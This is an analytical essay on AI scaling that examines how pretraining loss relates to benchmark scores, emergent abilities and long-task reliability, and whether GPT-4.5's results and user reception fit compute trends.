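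GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o and later models use o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually makes the average token longer, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its later models look worse on the chart than they are. For instance, if tokens became 3 percent longer, a corrected loss of 0.84 would appear as 0.865.

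Such an error would understate GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4, so it can't explain why GPT-4.5 appears better. It would matter more for GPT-5.2, whose lead over GPT-4 may be larger than the chart suggests. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable, because OpenAI released both after the change.

Larsen and colleagues worry about changes of this kind because a company could use them to manipulate the measure. In their extreme example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and a single such token makes the average loss infinite. They also mention training objectives other than predicting the next token, such as predicting several tokens at once. A company might adopt one for good reasons and then be unable to compare the new losses fairly with those of its older models.

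OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. How much this matters depends on the number of tokens and how much the loss varies between them. If the per-token losses were independent with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss would have a standard error of 0.02 for 10,000 tokens and 0.002 for a million. Real code is repetitive, so the standard errors would be larger.

But every model was tested on the same text. If the sample happened to contain unusually difficult code, that would have raised every model's loss, and much of the error would cancel in comparisons between models. The small sample therefore makes small differences, such as whether GPT-5.2 is slightly better than GPT-4, more doubtful than the larger gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

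The test also covers only code. A laboratory can lower its loss on code by putting more code into the training text, without making the model better at predicting prose. Raschka mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices behind progress in pretraining. Testing on code probably didn't favor GPT-4.5, and may have put it at a disadvantage, since Bloomberg's sources said that Orion had too little code to learn from. It is still unknown how its loss on ordinary prose compared with a forecast.

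### Toby Ord's doubt and Microsoft's figure

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Some of the company's code might have leaked into later training sets. Newer models may also have been trained on more recent code, which would help them predict libraries and programming habits that were rare when OpenAI trained GPT-4. And if OpenAI's models wrote part of the snapshot, its style might be easier for newer models to predict.

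All three would favour later models over earlier ones. They could account for some of the steep fall in 2026, and perhaps for some of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4. They can't easily explain why GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-5.2, which came out later and was presumably trained on newer text. They also don't fit the near tie between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, unless the change of tokenizer or a smaller training run hid the advantage. Ord's doubt is therefore a bigger problem for the recent acceleration than for premise 4.

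Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has since announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the set with OpenAI's permission. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. Suleyman said that comparisons with other laboratories might need bits per byte and different test sets.

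Microsoft reached almost the same loss, so the scores are less likely to merely reflect OpenAI's models recognising their own company's code. The test set itself could still have problems, since Microsoft used the same one. The result also doesn't test the power law, because that would require MAI-2's training compute and smaller models trained by the same methods for comparison.

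## How a lower loss becomes a better score on a task

Premise 5 is that ten times the compute brings gains most users hardly notice. We can't establish this from the size of the drop in loss, because the same drop can raise an exam score by eight points or by less than one. The gain depends mainly on how well the model already does the task. On long tasks, it also depends on how many steps the model has to get right in a row.

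### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Researchers often forecast a test score in two stages. They predict a model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve fitted to models they have already tested. This curve is S-shaped because accuracy levels off at both ends. On a test with four options, random guessing gets about 25% of the answers right, and the maximum is 100%.

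*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating their compute to their loss on the correct answers. This loss is closer to the task than the average loss over general text because it covers only the answers. Meta then fitted an S-curve relating answer loss to accuracy. The finished model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small model and scored slightly higher than the forecast.

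The second stage required much less extrapolation than the first, because Meta included its older and larger Llama 2 models when it fitted the S-curve. The example also covers only one benchmark. Still, it shows that a laboratory can sometimes predict a score, as well as a loss, before the large run.

A simple version of the S-curve is

$$\text{score} = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *L* is the loss, *L*₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The earlier comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla gives a rough value for *k*. Chinchilla's loss was 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Since guessing would score 25 percent, *k* is about 15.7.

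The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that using ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by 0.028. We can apply that drop to models at different points on this curve.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26.5% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| 58% | 66.2% | 8.2 |
| 86% | 90.3% | 4.3 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 |

The curve is probably too steep, since Chinchilla had other small advantages over Gopher. A flatter curve would shrink the gains in the middle rows but keep the pattern. In the middle of the curve, a 1.5 percent fall in loss raises the score by as much as companies advertise in many product launches, while at either end it barely changes the score.

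This is the best argument for premise 5. If most of what people ask a chatbot is either already easy for it or far beyond it, their requests fall in the top and bottom rows, and a better model will seem much like the old one. But the argument depends on how hard people's requests are for the model, which a scaling law doesn't describe. Two testers could compare the same pair of models and disagree about whether anything had improved, if one used a test that both models nearly ace and the other used a test on which both score around half.

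The change in the bottom row is also larger than it looks from the score, because errors drop by about a third, from 2.0 to 1.3 percent. Someone who asks one question at a time won't notice the difference, but it might be noticeable in a task that needs fifty correct answers in a row.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some researchers thought that certain abilities appeared all at once, rather than gradually along an S-curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and asked whether further scaling might bring more of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the usual examples. OpenAI's promise of "novel capabilities" at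 the launch of GPT-4.5 relied on something like this idea.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that the probability of a correct answer can rise smoothly with scale while a pass-or-fail score appears to jump.

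The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that an answer is *n* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If *p* is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token and *L* the loss on the answer, then the chance of full credit is

$$p^{\,n} = e^{-nL}$$

On a ten-token answer, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* = 0.5 succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The success rate is 3 percent at 0.7, 35 percent at 0.9 and 82 percent at 0.98. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) uses the same *xⁿ* form to explain why testing only a few widely spaced models makes the curve look like a jump. A researcher who had tested only the models at 0.5 and 0.9 would see the ability appear suddenly, although the loss had fallen steadily in between.

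The argument is useful to forecasters, who can track the probability and anticipate the improvement. It matters less to users, who often judge the output as pass or fail themselves. A program with one wrong token may not run, and it doesn't help the user that the model gave the right token a higher probability than last year's model did.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested Schaeffer's explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese. They scored checkpoints saved during training by accuracy and by two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss dropped below a certain value, so a coarse metric could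 not have created the turning point. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues then redefined an emergent ability as one that is present in models with a lower pretraining loss but not in those with a higher loss.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even a smooth measure can stay flat and then climb, like the lower half of an S-curve. On a four-option test, a model that hasn't learned the subject gives the correct option a probability of about 0.25, however much better it has become at predicting other text. That probability starts to climb when the model begins to learn the subject. Schaeffer and his co-authors also accepted that some jumps could be real.

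At least one kind of sudden jump in ability is certainly real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing the metric would not make this jump gradual. We don't know how many real tasks work like this, but a model as large as GPT-4 presumably had enough layers for most of them.

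The dispute matters to premise 5 mainly because it affects whether a laboratory can predict a model's scores before training it. If scores follow the smooth probability, OpenAI could have estimated before the run how much a tenfold increase would add on each test. If they depend on thresholds, the same increase might take a model past several of them or none. Either way, a model can reach exactly the loss the law predicts without gaining any new ability.

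### How reliably scores follow the loss

The S-curve applies only if a lower loss means a higher score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 (39 percent), the scores lay close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, scattered widely or showed no trend.

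Lower loss helps on more than the 39 percent of tasks classed as regular in this tally. The irregular tasks include those on which scores stay flat and then climb, even though an S-curve describes that pattern well. Scores on these tasks are hard to forecast from small models, but larger models do get better at them.

Lourie and colleagues also found that how models compare at the same loss can depend on the text used to measure it. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, the two sets of models did equally well on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, at any given loss. When they measured loss on code, the models trained on C4 scored much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better. OpenAI also measured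 the published losses of its base models on code, so those losses may be a poor guide to the models' other abilities if the training text changed between models.

Whether a task shows a trend also depends on the range of losses the models cover. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but none in a second, whose models covered a narrower range. A single tenfold step at GPT-4's scale covers a very narrow range, so an outsider who compares two models one step apart on a handful of tests should expect some scores to stay the same.

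Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic result by leaving out the loss. They related accuracy directly to compute with the formula

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *Q* is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. On a logarithmic compute axis this is another S-shaped curve. The team, at Apple, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

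In the paper's comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by 2 percent of the score on average, while two versions of the two-stage method were off by more than 6 percent. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7 percent. Its largest errors were 9.7 percent on GSM8K (mathematics problems) and 13.4 percent on LBPP (programming problems).

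OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI used models with a thousandth of the compute to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. On some individual problems, larger models did worse than smaller ones even though the average improved smoothly. A user who cared about one of those problems would have had good reason to be disappointed with a model whose average was on trend.

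The 39 percent from Lourie and colleagues is consistent with the small errors at Apple because Apple's team kept the training methods and text fixed, chose popular benchmarks and dropped runs that scored within five points of guessing. When the team trained on C4 alone, its models scored no better than chance on mathematics and code. Scores are therefore fairly predictable within one family of models once those models have begun to learn the task. The formulas describe base models, and Krajewski and colleagues caution that post-training can change the relationship.

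The most important condition seems to be that the models train on the same text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as they learned from the same data. They credit the finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that it held across changes in size, architecture, training settings and even the tokenizer. The 2026 paper mostly assumes the correspondence, so it adds little independent support.

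Models trained on different text can reach the same loss and still differ in ability. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Some publicly available models with the same average loss also scored differently on MMLU. The researchers then learned a weight for each token, so that tokens relevant to a skill counted for more, and the weighted loss predicted scores well.

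Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a similar gap on harder tests. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.81 when they instead ran worked solutions through each model and combined several statistics, such as how often the model's most likely prediction matched the next token in the solution. Agreement on rare tokens was the most useful single statistic.

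The low correlation suggests that loss on ordinary text is a poor way to choose between rival products. Much of the difference between them lies in a small share of tokens, which barely affect an average over ten million tokens of web pages. The correlation doesn't show that loss is a poor guide within one company's series, because these 18 models had different training text and post-training.

On mathematics and following instructions, how much a lower loss improves the score also depends partly on how much work a company does after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from thousands of models to estimate the best scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. These scores followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. On four of six benchmarks they barely changed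 as newer models came out, but on difficult mathematics problems they kept rising at the same compute. Base models already came close to the best scores on a knowledge test but fell well below them on mathematics and following instructions.

### Nursery rhymes and better text

Toby Ord accepts that GPT-4.5's loss probably stayed on trend, but thinks that each tenfold increase in compute now yields less practical ability. To show how both could be true, he describes a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. The model keeps getting better at predicting its text, so its loss keeps falling, but after a while it has learned what it can from Wikipedia and improves only at nursery rhymes. Ord suspects that real models are in a similar position. They have already trained on most books and much of recorded knowledge, and they learn little of value from more Reddit comments.

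The loss can fall in this way only if the test text also contains nursery rhymes. Suppose half of it is nursery rhymes and half is Wikipedia, and further training lowers the loss on the rhymes by 0.10 but doesn't change the loss on Wikipedia. The average falls by 0.05, nearly twice what the refit predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute, but the model is no more useful. Measuring the loss on Wikipedia alone would show no improvement. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, where training on more nursery rhymes or Reddit comments should help very little, so GPT-4.5's lower loss on that code is hard to explain in this way.

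The thought experiment also leaves out the size of the model. Laboratories use extra compute to train larger models as well as to train on more text, and a larger model can learn more from the same encyclopedia. They can also write or select text to teach a particular skill. Ord's argument is strongest if they instead run out of good text and fill the gap with whatever is left, which is close to what The Information's sources described.

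A milder version of Ord's point still holds, because most tokens don't matter much, even in useful text. Suppose that 2 percent of the tokens in a set of proofs decide whether the proof works. If a fall of 0.028 in the average loss came entirely from those tokens, their average loss would fall by 1.4, and the probability the model gives the correct token would typically quadruple. If the same fall came entirely from the other 98 percent instead, the model would write more fluent proofs with the same mistakes.

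Developers can also improve the training text while keeping compute fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be used to rank models trained on different text.

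At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text improved models as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and six years of better recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Better text thus accounted for most of the improvement in what these small models could do, and a scaling law fitted to any single collection of text would not have captured that gain.

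The figure of 12.0 may not hold for large models. GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on it many times. They add that the main benefit of better recipes may have been keeping very large runs stable, which doesn't show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also didn't test synthetic text.

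### When small gains compound

So far a small fall in loss has mostly meant a small gain, except in the middle of the S-curve. Long tasks are different. Suppose that a task takes *H* steps, that the model completes each step with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is *p* to the power *H*. Setting that chance equal to *s* and solving for the number of steps gives

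$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.75 percent, 277. Each time the error rate halves, the task length doubles, even though accuracy per step rises by only half a percentage point the first time and a quarter of a point the second.

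In the bottom row of the earlier table, the model improves from 98 to 98.7 percent, a gain of less than a point on a test of single questions. But if each question were a step in a longer job, the longest job the model had an even chance of finishing would grow from 34 steps to 53.

Nathan Lambert makes the same argument in *How scaling changes model behavior*, on Interconnects, using a comparison to chip factories. If a factory has a thousand steps and each is 99.9 percent reliable, only 36.8 percent of its output is usable. If each step is 99.99 percent reliable, about 90 percent of the output is usable. He thinks much of what people call emergence is this kind of improvement in reliability, and that it can take a test from looking impossible to looking solved.

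*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models can complete more steps before making a mistake, using a task designed to require no knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, it received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

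All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, so most of them would have scored about the same on a one-step test. The differences became clear over many turns, with the larger models keeping the correct total for longer. The gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, although Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family.

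But within 15 turns, even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of giving the correct total. A 50 percent chance after 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per step. The model started near 100 percent, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made at turn 100. Longer conversations also hurt accuracy even when every past answer was correct. Larger models largely overcame that problem, but not the effect of their own mistakes. The formula for *H* assumes a constant error rate, so it overstates how long a task models can finish when they answer directly.

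The formula can also be too pessimistic about real work, because a model may correct its own mistakes. It treats every step as equally risky, but a reader of Lambert's post pointed out that a 1 percent error rate might come from random slips, a few unusually hard steps or one skill that the model lacks. Slightly better prediction should reduce random slips but may not supply a missing skill, in which case any task that needs the skill will fail however reliable the other steps become. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their adding task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

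Compounding therefore limits premise 5 to short tasks. A fall in loss too small to notice in a single reply could still determine whether a model finishes a hundred-step task. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared models by size and did not report their pretraining loss or compute.

Sinha and colleagues found the largest differences between models with and without written reasoning. In a second test, they gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model as V3, so none of R1's improvement over V3 came from a lower pretraining loss.

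## Whether GPT-4.5's results fell below the trend, and what users noticed

GPT-4.5 is the only model in the reports of late 2024 with both a usable estimate of its training compute and a full set of published scores. It scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on a difficult science exam, where ten times the compute usually adds about 12 points. Yet many people who tried it could barely tell it from GPT-4o, and in a blind poll by Andrej Karpathy, voters preferred GPT-4o's answers on four out of five prompts.

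### The scores OpenAI published

At the launch, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME contains problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Models fix real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified and do freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer. MMMLU is a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. All scores are percentages.

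| Test | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | No like-for-like score | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 24.3 |
| GPQA | No like-for-like score | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | No like-for-like score | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | No like-for-like score | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | 7.3 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | No like-for-like score | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
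| MMMLU | No like-for-like score | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 3.6 |

OpenAI left the original GPT-4 out of this comparison. Epoch AI later could not find scores for the March 2023 version on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA, or on two mathematics tests. It instead used an update from June 2023 for GPQA Diamond and one mathematics test, and a more heavily revised version from April 2024 for the other. These scores therefore don't directly measure the effect of using ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute because it had better post-training than GPT-4 and may have used more compute.

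The SimpleQA result probably owes the most to the model's size. GPT-4.5 answered 37.1 percent of the questions wrongly, compared with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o. Each model's right and wrong answers add up to almost 100 percent, so neither often declined to answer, and GPT-4.5 made fewer mistakes because it knew more. The much smaller o3-mini got 80.3 percent wrong. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that a small model can learn to reason well but that broad knowledge takes a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, gives a similar result on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent correctly, o1 55 percent and GPT-4o 28 percent.

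o3-mini scored much higher than GPT-4.5 on competition mathematics and SWE-bench, although tmychow puts its price at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. But GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini on the freelance jobs. In the system card, GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. The research group METR tested an early version and found that it had an even chance of completing tasks about 30 minutes long, which put it between GPT-4o and o1.

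OpenAI wrote in the first version of the system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours. The reasons are unclear, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*.

### An extrapolation from Meta's models

A fair test of scaling needs models that differ in pretraining compute and in little else. OpenAI has not published scores for such a series, so tmychow used Meta's. (*‘GPT-4.5’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, credits the analysis to Chow and Gross-Whitaker.) Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, tmychow assumed that Meta's methods improved little between them. He or she fitted a trend of benchmark scores against compute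 to the eight models and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or above it.

The extrapolation is fairly short, since Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the analysis assumes GPT-4.5 used six to seven times as much. But the upper end of the trend depends heavily on that one Llama model. The next largest Llama 3 models have 70 billion parameters, so with the same amount of text they would have used about a sixth of its compute. An unusually good or bad result for the 405B model would change the slope of the trend line.

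Using Llama 3 for the trend also partly accounts for improvements in methods. If researchers compared GPT-4.5 with a trend from 2023, two years of better methods could keep its results on the trend even if extra compute had stopped helping. The Llama 3 models date from 2024, when OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, so their trend already includes much of that progress. As a check, tmychow also started from GPT-4 and counted effective compute, and got very similar results.

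The main weakness is that the method assumes OpenAI and Meta would get the same score from the same compute. Better text or post-training at OpenAI could put GPT-4.5 above Meta's trend even if its last tenfold increase in compute had achieved little. A reader of the analysis pointed out that post-training has become more effective over time, and perhaps more focused on popular tests, and that nobody can isolate its effect without access to the base models.

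On the launch page, OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's scores to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", where "unsupervised learning" is its term for pretraining. But it also credits changes in architecture and optimisation, and new post-training techniques that use data derived from smaller models. OpenAI doesn't say which models, but if they included reasoning models, some of GPT-4.5's gain in mathematics and science may have come from imitating their answers.

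### Twelve points for every tenfold increase

Epoch AI's regressions provide a second test, using models from many companies. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score close to chance on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection, they rise by about 17 points, although the trend is much noisier.

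The expected gain for GPT-4.5 depends on how much more compute it used than GPT-4o. The table below uses the earlier estimates of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, and assumes that OpenAI's GPQA scores are for the Diamond subset. The actual gain was 17.8 points.

| GPT-4o's compute (FLOP) | GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Multiple | Expected gain on GPQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
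| 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 17.2 |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 57 | 21.1 |

Only the most extreme combination predicts a larger gain than GPT-4.5 achieved. On Denain's trend, a 17.8-point gain would normally take about thirty times the compute. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each score has a sampling error of a little over three points, but this error is too small to change the result for the middle estimates.

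Better methods are a more serious problem here than in the Llama comparison. Denain notes that recent models outperform older ones trained with the same compute, so a new model should beat the line even if scaling has weakened. We can roughly allow for this by asking whether GPT-4.5 beat the line by more than GPT-4o did. The line starts at the chance score of 25 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching 54 percent at the central estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 17 points above that. The line gives 37 to 45 percent for GPT-4o, which scored 8 to 17 points above it. GPT-4.5 therefore beat the line by at least as much as GPT-4o did, and possibly by more. If the additional compute had done nothing, GPT-4.5 would have lost most of GPT-4o's lead over the line, unless better methods had made up the difference.

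The comparison with the original GPT-4 matters most for premise 3 and is also the hardest to make. The system card says that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". That could mean better methods, or it could be a confused way of saying that OpenAI used ten times the compute. If it means better methods, GPT-4.5 had about 130 times GPT-4's effective compute, and the trend implies a gain of about 25 points. GPT-4.5 gained at least that much if GPT-4 scored 46 percent or less. A model with GPT-4's compute would score about 41 percent on the trend line, so GPT-4.5 probably passed even this demanding version of the test.

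There is no equivalent test for MATH Level 5, because OpenAI's launch table doesn't include it. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used AIME instead. He said that ten times the compute had usually added about 10 points on GPQA and 20 on MATH, and asked why people were unimpressed by a model that had gained about 20 points over GPT-4o on GPQA and AIME. The AIME gain is less informative than it looks, because AIME is a different, harder test than MATH and the 2024 competition had only 30 problems. GPT-4.5 solved 11 of them, while GPT-4o solved fewer than three on average.

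Neither test shows that GPT-4.5 fell below the trend. Both could still have missed a moderate weakening of scaling, because better post-training might have made up for smaller gains from compute. But the scores clearly count against the impression that GPT-4.5 had hardly improved. They also limit premise 5, since gains of 18 points on GPQA and 24 on SimpleQA aren't small.

### What people preferred

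OpenAI also asked human testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2 percent of professional queries, and on 56.8 and 57.0 percent of queries in two other categories. Labenz thought the 63 percent deserved more respect, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. Expressed as odds, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 2.3 to 1, while GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was 1.7 to 1 on professional queries and 1.3 to 1 in the other two categories.

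A preference rate shows how often people chose the new model, but not how much better they thought it was. Mowshowitz wanted the test to include an "about the same" button, or to leave out questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Suppose the two models' answers were equally good on 70 percent of queries, and testers chose at random on those. An overall rate of 57 percent would then mean that GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of the rest. Users with harder questions would see a clear improvement, even if those who mostly asked easy ones noticed nothing.

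OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and the launch page doesn't give the number of testers or explain how OpenAI chose the queries. If the figures are biased, they probably favor GPT-4.5.

Karpathy's poll was public and less favourable. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reprints the post in which Karpathy explained it. He expected little improvement in mathematics or code because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so he chose five amusing prompts that tested humour, creativity and similar qualities, where he did expect progress. For each prompt he posted an image of two anonymous answers, followed by a vote, and promised to reveal after eight hours which model had written each answer. Investing.com's *GPT-4.5: Next big leap or overpriced mess?* (2025) reports GPT-4.5's share of the votes.

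| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A conversation in which GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4 | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| A to-do list for a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

The results surprised Karpathy, who thought GPT-4.5's answers were better in tone, rhythm and creativity. Some readers agreed with him and blamed the voters' taste. Mowshowitz tried the test and disagreed with the voters on only one prompt. On the three prompts where he chose the older model's answer, he thought both answers were bad. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* said the most obvious thing about each pair of answers was how similar they were.

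Five prompts are too few to show which model writes better, even if thousands of people voted on each one. If the models were equally good, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four of the five rounds about 19 percent of the time. If it had a 57 percent chance of winning each round, it would still do that badly about 11 percent of the time. The voters were also followers of one account on a social network, judging jokes and poems by their own standards. Still, the poll shows that GPT-4.5's advantage in writing wasn't large enough to be obvious to most of them.

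It is also unclear which model GPT-4.5 lost to. Karpathy wrote that one answer came from "4", while Willison says the winner was GPT-4o. If Karpathy meant the original GPT-4, voters preferred a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, and GPT-4o's better post-training can't explain the result.

A later test suggests that blind votes on short answers often show only small differences. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a website where users chose between answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. Only a slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

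### The model that people compared it with

When GPT-4.5 came out, most users had long since moved from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or the first reasoning models. According to tmychow, GPT-4.5 felt like a letdown mainly because users compared it with these intermediate models. OpenAI's launch video reinforced the comparison by showing how small the gains over GPT-4o were.

One LessWrong commenter called this a sorites paradox, after the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The commenter thought GPT-4o was something like GPT-4.25, and that a direct comparison with the original GPT-4 would show obvious improvements.

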